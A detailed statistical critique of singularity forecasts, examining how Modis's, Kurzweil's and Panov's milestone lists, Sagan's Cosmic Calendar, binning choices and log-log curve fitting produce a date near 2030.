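Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that the acceleration doesn't depend on his choice of events. His evidence is a chart that combines fifteen lists of key events, and he names three of the sources: the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thick band because compilers date the same event differently, but the band slopes steadily toward the present. He then shows the canonical milestones, which remove the "noise" of the separate lists, and sees the same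 progression.

The second chart was almost bound to look like the first, because it summarises the same data. All three of the sources that Kurzweil names are in Modis's collection, as are most of the fifteen lists. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own. Modis gathered the lists and published the result three years before Kurzweil's book came out, although Kurzweil's statement that Modis "analyzed these lists" could give the impression that Kurzweil had gathered them. Citing a date from "Kurzweil's chart" and a date from Modis's list as two findings therefore counts the same data twice.

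### Inside the thirteen lists

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he found twelve lists made by other people and added one of his own. Only two of these lists, his own and one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, answer his question: what are the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe? The others are timelines and tables that people made for other purposes.

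| List | Subject | Dates | Dates in the last 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan, Cosmic Calendar | Big Bang to the present | 47 | 10 |
| American Museum of Natural History | Big Bang to Columbus | 20 | 2 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | history of life | 16 | 0 |
| University of Arizona website | history of life | 17 | 0 |
| Paul Boyer | Big Bang to modern science | 23 | 4 |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, physicists | Big Bang to *Homo sapiens* | 23 | 0 |
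| Jean Heidmann, astronomer | Big Bang to Galileo | 12 | 2 |
| Table from a symposium in Los Angeles | history of life | 18 | 0 |
| Phillip Tobias, anthropologist | apes and humans | 23 | 1 |
| David Nelson, biochemist | history of life | 22 | 0 |
| *The First Humans* | primates and humans | 23 | 0 |
| *From Lucy to Language* | human ancestors | 14 | 0 |
| Modis | Big Bang to the Internet | 25 | 9 |

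The lists in the paper's appendix add up to 283 dates, although Modis gives the total as 302. The last column leaves out entries that only mark the present.

For recent history, the thirteen lists provide very few independent sources. Seven of them have nothing from the last 5,000 years, and 19 of the 28 dates in that period come from Sagan and Modis. Modis also had to supply the exact years for Sagan's calendar, the museum's timeline and Boyer's list, so he set 25 of the 28 dates himself. Some of these, such as Columbus's voyage in 1492, are matters of record, but others required a lot of judgment. For example, one of Boyer's last entries is humanity's "remarkable understanding of nature", which Modis dated to 100 years ago, the same as his own milestone for modern physics.

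The last four canonical milestones are the Industrial Revolution, modern physics, the group that includes DNA and nuclear energy, and the Internet. All four have exactly the same dates as in Modis's own list. He acknowledges this, saying he needed twentieth-century data because the other authors had neglected it, and that the other twelve lists influenced his.

The canonical milestones therefore combine many people's judgement about the Cambrian with one person's judgement about the twentieth century, and the singularity date depends heavily on the most recent gaps. If the list had stopped at the Renaissance milestone in 1461, the last gap would have been 901 years, and Modis's interval ratio of 2.13 would have given a singularity date of 1461 + 901/1.13, or about 2258. This estimate is rough because it uses a single gap, but it gives an idea of how much the date near 2030 depends on entries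 that only Modis supplied.

Some of the older entries overlap too. The table from Los Angeles and Tobias's chapter are in the same conference volume. Boyer's list and Sagan's both put "first humans" at 2.6 million years ago and "widespread use of stone tools" at 1.7 million years ago, in the same words. Since Modis dated both lists, he probably reused Sagan's dates for Boyer's entries.

But the lists are not all copies of one original. Their dates for the human use of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and their dates for *Homo sapiens* from 100,000 to 1.7 million years ago. Modis argued that combining thirteen lists greatly reduces the uncertainty. This is true for disagreements like these, but averaging can't remove an error that all the lists contain.

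### Sagan's Cosmic Calendar

Sagan's list is the longest, with a sixth of all the dates. He published it in 1977, in *The Dragons of Eden*, to help readers picture long stretches of time. He compressed the history of the universe into one year, with the Big Bang at the start of 1 January and the present at the end of 31 December. Modis converted the calendar by assuming that the universe is 15 billion years old, which makes one day equal to 41 million years, one minute to about 28,500 years and one second to about 475 years.

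These units are still visible in the converted dates. Fifteen entries in a row, from the first worms 620 million years ago to early hominids 41 million years ago, fall one calendar day apart. Ten more, from the first dynasties in Egypt and Sumer to the Renaissance, fall about one second apart. Within each run the gaps don't shrink, and together the runs make up more than half of Sagan's list. The acceleration comes from the places where he switches to a smaller unit.

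Spacing events evenly within each unit of time, then switching to a smaller unit, could by itself produce something like a hyperbola. The daily entries go back fifteen days, so the rate there, one per day, equals 15 divided by the distance into the past. The entries at one-second intervals go back ten seconds, so the rate there, one per second, equals 10 divided by the distance. If a list gives one event for each of the last ten or fifteen intervals in every unit, its rate of events will rise roughly in proportion to 1/x, where x is the distance into the past, whatever the events are.

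Modis noticed this problem, writing that Sagan seemed to go through the calendar slot by slot instead of following the spacing of the events. He kept the list anyway. The other lists presumably dilute the effect for the earlier periods, but they contain much less to dilute it with for the historical period.

In *Cosmic Calendar*, a later exhibit version of Sagan's calendar, Druyan and Soter describe most of the dates as imprecise estimates. They put the invention of agriculture 23 seconds before midnight, which is about 9,900 years ago on their scale. Modis's conversion of Sagan's original puts it 19,000 years ago. Of all the dates in the thirteen lists, Sagan's original date for agriculture is the closest to the canonical milestone "techniques for starting fire", dated 19,200 years ago. That milestone may exist only because of a date that Druyan and Soter have since roughly halved.

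### Panov's mainly Russian bibliography

None of Panov's thirty references is among Modis's. By Korotayev's count, eighteen are by Russian scientists, nine are Russian translations of Western works and three are Western works in English. Modis used only English-language sources, one of them a translation from French. Korotayev says the two men drew mostly on different scientific traditions.

Some shared errors can be ruled out for Panov's list. He dates the Neolithic revolution to between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and has no milestone near 19,000 years ago, so his list does not share the apparent error in Sagan's date for agriculture. He also could not have taken his twentieth-century milestones from Modis's paper, because he didn't read it until 2018.

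Panov's Russian sources are less unusual than their language suggests, though. Seven of his eighteen Russian references are articles in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, three on the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and four on early stone-tool cultures and sites. Three of the translations appeared in the Russian edition of *Scientific American*, the magazine in which Barrow and Silk had published their list.

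When Panov published in English, he added to his sources four articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used. Korotayev explains in a footnote that he therefore fitted his curve to the dates in the Russian version, for "the purity of experiment". He also notes where the dates in the two versions differ. If Panov's ranges are replaced by their midpoints, no date differs by more than 8 percent of its distance from the present. The precaution was reasonable, but it changed very little because a Soviet encyclopaedia and Britannica summarise much the same geology.

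### Shared dates and shared boundaries

Some of the overlap between the two bibliographies is established knowledge. Geologists date old rocks by radioactive decay. Half of any quantity of uranium-238 turns into lead in about 4.5 billion years, so the proportion of lead to uranium in a crystal gives its age. Laboratories in Moscow and Geneva use the same decay rates. If two authors both date the end of the dinosaurs to 66 million years ago because that is when it happened, their agreement is no reason for suspicion.

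Even an error shared by all dates from radioactive decay would have little effect on the singularity date. If every such date were 2 percent too old, each gap between them would also be 2 percent too long, so the ratio from one gap to the next would stay the same. The recent gaps, which affect the singularity date most, come from written records and would not change.

Shared conventions about what counts as a boundary could do more harm, because they influence which dates an author includes. Nineteenth-century geologists divided the past into eras and periods according to the fossils in the rocks, and an international commission now maintains this time scale. Archaeologists named stone-tool cultures after sites where they found typical tools, including several in France. European scholars divided written history into ancient, medieval and modern. Panov used these divisions, all of which he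 could find in his encyclopaedia.

| Scheme | Panov's entries that open a period in it |
|---|---|
| Geological time scale | Paleozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene, Quaternary |
| Archaeological periods | Palaeolithic, Chellean, Acheulean, Mousterian, Upper Palaeolithic, Neolithic |
| Historical periods | Ancient world, Iron Age and Axial Age, Middle Ages, modern period |
| None of these | origin of life, oxygen crisis, steam and electricity, information revolution, collapse of the Communist bloc |

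Fifteen consecutive entries in Panov's list of 20, from the Cambrian explosion to the printed book, mark the start of a standard period. He did not copy the boundaries mechanically. Geologists now date the start of the Quaternary to 2.6 million years ago, for example, but he dates it to 4.4 million, when he thinks the human line separated from the other apes.

Modis's canonical milestones seldom name geological periods, but Sagan, his largest source, names eras or periods in eleven entries, from the Cambrian to the Cenozoic. Sagan and Panov's encyclopaedia articles therefore both follow the geological time scale. Modis's and Panov's lists can be compared directly for later periods. The next table gives all of Panov's entries between 40,000 and 500 years ago, in years before 2000, with the nearest milestone in Modis's list.

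| Start of | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Palaeolithic | 35,800 | 40,000 |
| Neolithic | 11,000 | 10,500 |
| Ancient world | 4,907 | 5,500 |
| Axial Age | 2,437 | 2,650 |
| Middle Ages | 1,440 | 1,485 |
| Modern period | 539 | 500 |

All six pairs agree to within about 12 percent. Over this stretch, each of Modis's milestones is on average about half as far from the present as the one before. If Panov had placed his entries without regard to the same events, each would have had roughly a one in three chance of landing that close to one of Modis's, and all six would have done so about once in a thousand tries. This figure is rough because the table covers the stretch where the lists match best; the next pair, for the age of steam, is 225 against 165 years. Still, it is hard to believe that the two men chose these turning points independently. Either these six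 changes stand out to anyone who looks, or both men had learned the same outline of history.

The acceleration depends on which divisions Panov takes from the outline. Geologists divide eras into periods, and the ten periods from the Cambrian to the Paleogene each lasted between about 25 and 80 million years, with no steady shortening. If Panov had listed the start of every period, half a billion years of his curve would have been nearly flat. Instead he lists only the starts of eras until 66 million years ago, when the latest era began, and then the starts of two periods within that era. After that he changes to stone-tool cultures, and then to the periods of written history. Each change brings in a finer scale, much as Sagan goes from days to seconds.

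Panov could reply that he was choosing large changes, and that the names of the periods are incidental. He would be partly right. Geologists ended the Mesozoic where the fossils change abruptly, so a standard boundary is evidence that something happened. But it is weaker evidence that the start of the Mousterian, when Neanderthals began making finer tools, was a change as large as the end of the Mesozoic.

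Biological classification can have a similar effect. A reviewer told Modis about Richard Coren's list of thirteen "critical transitions", and Modis thought it somewhat corroborated his own result. Six of Coren's transitions are the first appearances of mammals, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo*, archaic *Homo sapiens* and modern humans. Each of these groups contains the next. The gaps between them shrink from 142 million years to 180,000, but the gaps in a list of the groups that contain the domestic cat (mammals, carnivores, the cat family, the genus *Felis*, the cat itself) would shrink in much the same way. Nearly half of Coren's list follows from choosing one living species and tracing the groups it belongs to, so the list is less of a separate source than it appears.

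### The pull of the recent

The fossil record is also biased toward the present, an effect palaeontologists call the *pull of the recent*. When they count how many kinds of animal lived at a given time, they usually assume that a group existed throughout the interval between its earliest and latest known members. For a group that is still alive, that interval extends to today.

Two genera might each have lasted 60 million years and left a single fossil, from near the start of that time. One is still alive, so palaeontologists count it as existing for the full 60 million years, even though they have found no fossils from most of that time. The other died out 200 million years ago, so they count it only at the date of its one fossil. If many genera are like these, the count will rise toward the present even when the true number has stayed the same.

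Palaeontologists disagree about how large the pull of the recent is. It most directly affects counts of diversity. Korotayev expected a hyperbola partly because his earlier work with the biologist Alexander Markov had found that the diversity of marine life grew hyperbolically. Such a curve would need to be corrected for this effect before it could support the milestone lists.

The pull of the recent doesn't change the dates in the lists, which record when groups first appeared, but a similar bias affects which groups the compilers include. Between the Cambrian and the first stone tools, the Modis–Kurzweil list includes mammals, birds, flowering plants, primates, orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans. Except for the dinosaurs, nearly every group it names is alive today, and the later ones are all close relatives of ours. The sources add to this bias because three of the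 thirteen lists cover only primates and human ancestors. Those three contribute 60 dates, all from the last 60 million years, a period that makes up 1.5 percent of the history of life. No list in the collection covers insects or fungi in comparable detail.

Preservation adds to the imbalance because erosion or heat is more likely to have destroyed older rocks, which makes early turning points harder to find and to tell apart. Even compilers who read different languages rely on the same surviving rocks.

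### What other traditions could add

A list by someone who had never learned to divide history into ancient, medieval and modern periods would be a better check on Modis's list than Panov's is. Soviet historians explained history quite differently from Western ones, but they divided it into slave-owning, feudal and capitalist stages at roughly the same dates. Panov's entry for the Middle Ages mentions the feudal economy, and both his entry and Modis's include the fall of Rome.

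Other traditions divide the past in ways that don't lead to 2030. Chinese historians have long divided their history by dynasty. The Han ruled for about four centuries, and the Tang, Song, Ming and Qing for roughly three each. These lengths give no sign of a singularity. In Hindu tradition the four ages of the world get shorter, in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the current one has more than 400,000 years left.

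Neither of these is a fair test, since a new dynasty is not usually a turning point in technology and the Hindu ages don't come from historical records. A better test would be to ask historians trained in such traditions to name the greatest changes in how people have lived, without showing them an existing list, and then fit the same curve to their answers. If the resulting dates were close to 2030, the European scheme could not be responsible, although a shared habit of memory still could be. If they were scattered over several centuries, the match between Modis's and Panov's dates would seem much more likely to come from similar schooling.

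Such a test could cover only about the last 11,000 years, which include nine of the 27 milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil list and eight of Panov's 20. There is no second tradition for older events, because geologists in Beijing and Delhi use the same time scale as those in Moscow and London. Checking the older milestones would require a rule for choosing events, decided before anyone looks at the dates.

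## How the present fixes the date

The singularity date depends mainly on the last few entries in each list, where Modis's and Panov's lists are nearly the same. They disagree most about the long stretch between the Cambrian explosion and the first modern humans. Korotayev takes that disagreement as a sign that the lists are independent, but it has almost no effect on the date.

### The last few entries

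The formula from the invented list gives the singularity date by dividing the last gap by α − 1 and adding the result to the date of the last milestone. Older milestones, which span four billion years, affect the date only through α. The last two milestones are 1950 and 1995 in Modis's list and 1950 and 1991 in Panov's, so the last gaps are 45 and 41 years. With these gaps, any α between 2 and 2.7 puts the singularity date between 2015 and 2040.

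Panov's singularity date depends far more on the date of his last entry than on the date of the origin of life. His list has 18 steps from the origin of life to 1950, and his α is averaged over those steps. If life had begun two billion years ago instead of four, α would fall by a factor of the eighteenth root of 2, or about 4 percent, from 2.67 to 2.57. The singularity date would then be about a year and a half later. If Panov had dated his last entry to 2000 instead of 1991, the last gap would be 50 years and the singularity date would move from 2016 to 2030.

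Panov's error tolerance doesn't remove this sensitivity. Panov allows each date to move by 30 percent of its distance from the present, or about 16 years either way for 1950. Moving the 1950 entry within that range and keeping 1991 fixed gives singularity dates from 2006 to 2025.

These figures come from the shortcut. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) instead fits a curve to the whole list. The older milestones largely determine the constant C and the exponent β in that fit, but they do little to fix t*. Moving the endpoint from 2027 to 2037 increases the time from 1950 to the endpoint by about 13 percent. The increase is 5 percent measured from 1835, 2 percent from 1500, a tenth of a percent from the Neolithic revolution and about two millionths of a percent from the Cambrian explosion. Because the fit works with percentages, the last two changes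 hardly affect it.

Each recent gap gives a singularity date if we hold C and β at Korotayev's values and require the gap to lie exactly on his curve.

| List | Gap begins | Length in years | Endpoint implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 1461 | 314 | 2094 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 1775 | 125 | 2028 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 1900 | 50 | 2001 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 1950 | 45 | 2041 |
| Panov | 1500 | 335 | 2093 |
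| Panov | 1835 | 115 | 2041 |
| Panov | 1950 | 41 | 2024 |

Gaps that begin later have more influence on t*. In Panov's list, the gap that begins in 1950 has about six times as much influence as the one that begins in 1835. Averaging the implied endpoints with these weights gives 2031 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2028 for Panov's, within two years of the 2029 and 2027 that Korotayev found. Four gaps from one list and three from the other are enough to approximately reproduce his dates.

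The match between 2027 and 2029 is therefore mostly a match between a few modern entries. Modis and Panov both put a milestone at 1950 and the next one in the 1990s. They probably chose the 1990s because they were writing around 2000 and wanted a recent turning point to bring their lists up to date. Modis chose the Internet and the human genome, while Panov chose the end of the Communist bloc and the globalization of information, so their 1990s milestones are four years apart.

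### Cutting the list short

If history follows one curve, a list that ends at an earlier milestone should give the same endpoint. Panov's list allows a rough test. The next table shows the endpoints found by cutting the list at successive milestones and applying the formula with α = 2.67, using only the last gap before each cut. Where Panov gives a range of dates, the calculation uses the midpoint.

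| Last milestone kept | Last gap | Calculated time left | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 BC | 2,850 | 1,707 | 1057 |
| AD 515 | 1,165 | 698 | 1213 |
| 1500 | 985 | 590 | 2090 |
| 1835 | 335 | 201 | 2036 |
| 1950 | 115 | 69 | 2019 |
| 1991 | 41 | 25 | 2016 |

The dates seem to settle down as the list gets longer, largely because so little time is left when the list runs close to the present that even a poor estimate has to land near the endpoint. Measured against Korotayev's endpoint of 2027, a list cut off in 515 gives less than half the correct time left, and one cut off in 1991 gives about two-thirds of it. Those errors are not very different as proportions, but the first is 814 years and the second is 11.

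The singularity date calculated from Modis's list varies more with the choice of last milestone. With his ratio of 2.13, ending the list in 1775 gives 2053, ending it in 1900 gives 2011, and ending it in 1950 gives 1994. His next milestone, the Internet, is dated 1995, a year after the singularity date in that last calculation. Adding it moves the date to 2035.

Panov's list could still encourage someone who believes in a real law. Every cut from 1500 onward gives a singularity date within about 65 years of 2027, which would have been an impressive forecast in 1500.

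A list compiled around 2000 and then cut at 1500 still contains the events that someone in 2000 thought important. Panov's list has no events between the start of the Middle Ages and the printed book, a gap of 985 years. A scholar living in 1500 would probably have found several turning points in that gap, and the most recent ones would have seemed especially large. Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who arrived at a singularity date of 1540.

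Cutting a list short can't show whether its regularity comes from history or from the compiler, because every cut of a perfectly regular list gives the same endpoint. If the invented list with the endpoint of 1600 is cut at 1200, for example, the formula gives 1200 + 400, which is again 1600. Likewise, if Panov had spaced his milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale measured back from his own time, the shortened lists would still give his own time as the endpoint.

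### Henry Adams's dates

A list actually compiled long ago doesn't have this problem. If the law is real, lists from 1700, 1800 and 1900 should all give dates near 2030, apart from errors in the chronology. If the lists instead reflect how people see the past, each should give a date soon after it was written.

The earliest attempt Korotayev knows of to calculate such a date from human history is by the American historian Henry Adams (1909). In *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physics, where the same substance can be ice, water or steam. He believed human thought had passed through a Religious Phase and then, from 1600, a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Descartes. An Electric Phase would come next, followed by an Ethereal Phase of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

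Adams proposed that each phase lasts the square root of the length of the one before, in years. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The Electric Phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917, and the Ethereal Phase about four. That would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, twelve years after he wrote.

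Adams also considered that the Mechanical Phase might continue for another hundred years, for a total of 400. The Electric Phase would then last 20 years and the Ethereal Phase about four and a half, which gives a date of roughly 2025. Korotayev mentions both results in a footnote and remarks that the second is not far from the 2027 he found in Panov's list.

That agreement is very weak evidence, because Adams gives several possible end dates for the Mechanical Phase and his rule produces a different limit for each. One of those dates is 1870, when he thought the dynamo turned society toward electricity.

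| Mechanical Phase ends | Limit of thought |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 2025 |

In each case the limit comes between 20 and 25 years after the chosen ending. Adams got 2025 because he supposed, for the sake of argument, that the phase would end in 2000. When he used a turning point his contemporaries could recognise, he got a date in his own generation. He thought 1900 might mark the sharpest and fastest change of direction the human mind had ever made.

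This is what the artefact explanation predicts, but it is only one case, and not a good one. Adams had a single phase with two dates and a rule, rather than a list of milestones. The rule also depends on the unit of time. In months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the Electric Phase would last five years and the whole sequence would end before 1906. Adams reaches a limit only because he stops at the Ethereal Phase. Repeated square roots approach 1, not zero, so any further phases would each have lasted at least a year and the series would have had no end.

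Adams may not have meant it as a forecast. Shaddox notes in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge* that some critics think Adams didn't intend the book to be taken seriously.

A proper test would need many old chronologies. Universal histories with tables of great events have been in print for centuries. A researcher could date the entries in a few dozen of them, fit the same curve to each, and compare the resulting singularity dates with the years of publication. Older authors knew nothing of geological time, but that would matter less than it seems, because the singularity date depends mostly on the milestones of written history.

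### Kelly's moving singularity

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay in his online book *The Technium*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts how such a test would turn out. He discusses Kurzweil's chart of major events, whose line stops about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly calls the singularity a mirage that moves with the observer. He argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.) Kelly expects people in 3006 to find one approaching too.

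Kurzweil writes that technology is now reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Kelly replies that an exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity doubles every ten years, its graph up to 2000 and its graph up to 2010 have exactly the same shape once you rescale the vertical axis. Both look flat for most of their length and steep at the right-hand edge.

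This is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who finds a singularity in an exponential. But it doesn't apply to Korotayev's curve, which is a hyperbola and so has a special date that stays the same however one draws the graph.

Kelly's more serious objection concerns the time axis of Kurzweil's charts, which measures years before the present on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, so they reach zero at the present. Whoever draws the chart sets that endpoint by choosing the date to count from.

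A wrong endpoint barely bends the line. If we count back from 1800, as Kelly's Franklin would have done, each gap between Modis's milestones from agriculture to the Industrial Revolution takes up between 45 and 93 percent of the time that was left until 1800. Counting toward 2029 instead gives a tidier range of 40 to 61 percent. But on a chart covering eight powers of ten, the largest shift in any of these points is less than 3 percent of the chart's height, which few readers would notice. Korotayev improved on this by letting t* vary instead of fixing the endpoint in advance, but the handful of recent gaps described above then determines t*.

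Kurzweil answered Kelly within months. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he said that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, where seeing further becomes difficult, and not to a point of infinity. That is a reasonable use of the word, and his book had already said that growth rates would stay finite. But a curve that never becomes infinite has no t* to calculate, so he can no longer claim that the milestones date the singularity and would need another argument for 2045.

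### Why the curve fits so well

Most of the R² of 0.999 in Korotayev's analysis comes from the way the graph is built. That R² is the most striking number in the analysis, and readers may think it too high to be an artifact of perspective.

Korotayev plots the rate of milestones against the time left until t*. The rate is one divided by the gap to the next milestone, so the graph compares each gap with the time left. The gap is part of the time left, so it can't be longer, and it is seldom very much shorter. As the time left falls from four billion years to 77 years, the gaps have to fall too, and the points almost inevitably lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes.

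We can calculate how close the dates would be by chance. Suppose a compiler who knows no history puts the first milestone four billion years before the endpoint, then picks the next at random from the time that remains, with every moment equally likely. The compiler keeps picking from the time left after the latest milestone until only decades remain.

R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points. From four billion years to 77 is 7.7 powers of ten, and points spread evenly over that range have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 7.7²/12, or about 4.9. The darts add a scatter with a variance of 0.19. R² is therefore about

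4.9/(4.9 + 0.19) = 0.96

A list with no historical content gets 0.96. The same random points spread over only two powers of ten would get about 0.64, so the higher figure comes mostly from the graph's enormous range.

The comparison with an exponential curve has the same weakness. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for the hyperbola and 0.2755 for an exponential in calendar time, and correctly concludes that Kurzweil chose the wrong curve. But an exponential would fit the dart-thrower's list just as badly.

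Korotayev's series for the early universe is an extreme case. It covers about sixty powers of ten in time, from the first instants after the Big Bang to the formation of the Sun, and its R² is 0.999996. Korotayev dates each phase by its midpoint and defines the rate as one divided by the length of the phase. The grand unification epoch, for example, lasted from 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻³⁶ seconds. Its start is so close to zero by comparison that its length is practically 10⁻³⁶ seconds, or twice its midpoint, which makes the rate 0.5 divided by the midpoint. This would be true of any phase much longer than everything before it, and Korotayev's fitted constant of 0.549 is close to that 0.5.

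Biologists and geologists have run into a similar problem. In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler showed that sediment seems to build up more slowly when measured over longer periods, and in 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported the same for rates of evolution. Some of this slowing is real, because longer periods include more pauses and reversals, but measurement error alone can produce it. Suppose a bone stays the same size in a species over time, but a researcher's measurements are off by 1 percent. The bone will seem to change by 0.1 percent a year if the specimens are ten years apart, and a thousand times more slowly if they are ten thousand years apart.

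In 2024 Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu argued that errors of this kind explain why evolution so often seems faster over short periods. When they shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, the hyperbola remained, because each rate was still some number divided by time and plotted against time. The data have even less influence on the curve from a milestone list, because every milestone counts as exactly one, whereas the numerator of an evolutionary rate is a measured change.

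### What the darts don't explain

The darts give an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.999 for Panov's list. The difference is larger than it looks, because 0.96 leaves 4 percent of the variation unexplained and 0.999 leaves a tenth of a percent. A typical gap in Panov's list differs from the curve by a little under 20 percent, while a typical gap in the dart-thrower's list would be off by a factor of about 2.7.

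Panov's milestones are therefore spaced much more evenly than chance would make them. All 19 of his gaps take up between 38 and 81 percent of the time left until 2027. A dart falls in that range 43 percent of the time, and 19 in a row would do so about once in ten million lists. (The range was chosen after looking at the gaps, so the true figure is less extreme, but not by enough to rescue the darts.)

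The even spacing may come from history, but it may also come from the compiler. People who divide up the past avoid putting two major turning points close together, and they look harder for one when a long stretch is empty. This habit needn't be strict to produce a close fit. Someone who placed each milestone at random, but always between 38 and 81 percent of the way from the previous one to the endpoint, would get an R² of about 0.998. Modis's widening bins would have a similar effect on his list.

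Panov noticed that his interval ratio of 2.67 is close to the mathematical constant e (2.718), but left open why. Korotayev shows that the equations become particularly neat if the two are equal. The darts suggest a more mundane explanation, since the average interval ratio in the dart-thrower's list is exactly e. The match may also be a coincidence, because the ratio depends on how finely an author divides history. Modis's ratio is 2.13, and according to Korotayev, Leonid Grinin's list of technological turning points, which includes secondary ones, has a ratio closer to the square root of e, about 1.65.

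### A real limit would also be near

None of this counts directly against a real singularity. If change had been accelerating toward 2029 for four billion years, a careful historian writing in 2000 would find the latest milestones close together and the endpoint a few decades ahead, as in Modis's and Panov's lists.

If the process ends in 2029, it is only a mild coincidence that Panov's list appeared within a few decades of the end, even though the process has lasted four billion years. Such a list requires writing, archaeology and reliable dates for old rocks, and geologists began to date rocks by radioactive decay only in the first decade of the twentieth century. By 2029, such lists will have been possible for about 120 years, and an author picked at random from that period would have roughly a one in four chance of working within 30 years of the end.

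We may not be able to distinguish the two explanations by waiting for later lists either. Modis now counts the emergence of AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023. Adding it to the end of his canonical list makes the last gap between milestones 28 years and moves the singularity date from 2035 to 2048. Kelly would say that the date is later because the observer is looking from a later year. Korotayev could say that the acceleration was real until it began to slow in the 1970s, and that milestones now arrive later than the old curve predicts. Both expect lists compiled in 2050 to give later dates, but they disagree about lists compiled in 1800. Those should give dates in the twenty-first century if Korotayev is right and in the nineteenth if Kelly is.

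## Choices in selecting, grouping, dating and fitting events

To get a singularity date from a set of historical dates, someone has to decide which events count, which belong together, what date to give each group and which curve to fit. Modis and Panov explained most of these decisions, so we can work out how much each one affects the result.

### How Modis grouped his dates

Modis sorted his dates into bins that widen with age. He chose the widths so that every bin held one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone. He says this choice was not arbitrary, because it became obvious once he had plotted the dates with bins of different sizes.

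Bins like these largely guarantee even logarithmic spacing. Suppose something important happened every thousand years or so for the last million years. Dividing that period into ten equal bins would give ten milestones about 100,000 years apart and no singularity date. If the ten bins instead doubled in width going back, the milestones would fall about 768,000, 384,000 and 192,000 years ago, and so on, with a singularity in the present.

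The real dates are less regular than that. The next table shows how many of the dates in the appendix to Modis's paper, and how many of his canonical milestones, fall in each tenfold step back from 2000.

| Years before 2000 | Dates in the thirteen lists | Canonical milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | 69 | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 62 | 3 |
| 10 to 100 million | 24 | 3 |
| 1 to 10 million | 50 | 2 |
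| 100,000 to 1 million | 19 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 17 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 3 |

The original dates are very uneven, but almost every step ends up with three milestones. The original dates still crowd toward the present, because each step is ten times shorter than the one above it. Their rate rises roughly in proportion to 1/x^0.9, where x is time before the present. Grouping the dates into steps therefore created most of the regularity in the acceleration, but not the acceleration itself.

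Modis's method aims for one milestone per logarithmic bin, so it can't provide evidence that milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He did have good reasons to group the dates. Three of his lists cover only primates and human ancestors, which is largely why 50 dates fall between 1 and 10 million years ago, and it would be unreasonable to count those as 50 turning points. Bins of equal length would also have been useless over 15 billion years.

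Some canonical dates differ from every date the lists give for the main event. Five of the thirteen lists date the Cambrian explosion or the start of the Cambrian, all to between 500 and 570 million years ago. The canonical date is 430 million years ago, apparently because the cluster also includes the first land plants, insects and reptiles. Modis warns that the asteroid collision may look misdated for the same reason. He dates it to about 55 million years ago instead of 66 million, and the correct date would lengthen the gap to his next milestone by 44 percent.

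The bins sort entries only by date, so a dating error can also put an event in the wrong cluster. The appendix lists the astronomer Jean Heidmann's entry for the invention of writing at 40,000 years ago, close to the first rock art. This is probably an error, since four other lists put writing between 5,000 and 6,300 years ago.

The fitted curve uses only the milestones' dates, so changing their names doesn't affect it. In the version Kurzweil used, techniques for starting fire date from 19,200 years ago and agriculture from 11,000 years ago. In Modis's 2022 article on entropy and complexity, the two dates are swapped, but the fitted curve is the same.

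### Equal importance and equal totals

Modis defines importance as added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he treats all milestones as equally important. He therefore derives his complexity curve entirely from the gaps between milestones.

The definition also makes a milestone's complexity depend on what happens later. In 2002, Modis expected the next milestone 38 years after the Internet milestone of 1995. He later decided that it had arrived after 28 years, in the form of AI, which raised the complexity of the Internet milestone by about a third.

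Modis defends the assumption that milestones are equally important with Pareto's rule, by which 20 percent of milestones account for 80 percent of all complexity. He argues that if an author keeps only the largest milestones, those will be similar in size. But in the distribution behind the rule, the same proportions hold again within the top 20 percent, so the five or six largest of his 28 milestones would account for about four-fifths of the combined complexity of all 28.

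Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, defends the assumption of equal importance more modestly. He calls it a simplification, and says that each milestone was transformative enough to make them all broadly comparable. He describes the method as approximate and heuristic, which seems fair but is hard to reconcile with using it to forecast the next milestone for around 2050.

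The assumption does not directly affect the singularity date, which depends only on the gaps between milestones. It matters because events qualify for the list by their importance, and under Modis's definition nobody can calculate an event's importance until the next milestone has arrived.

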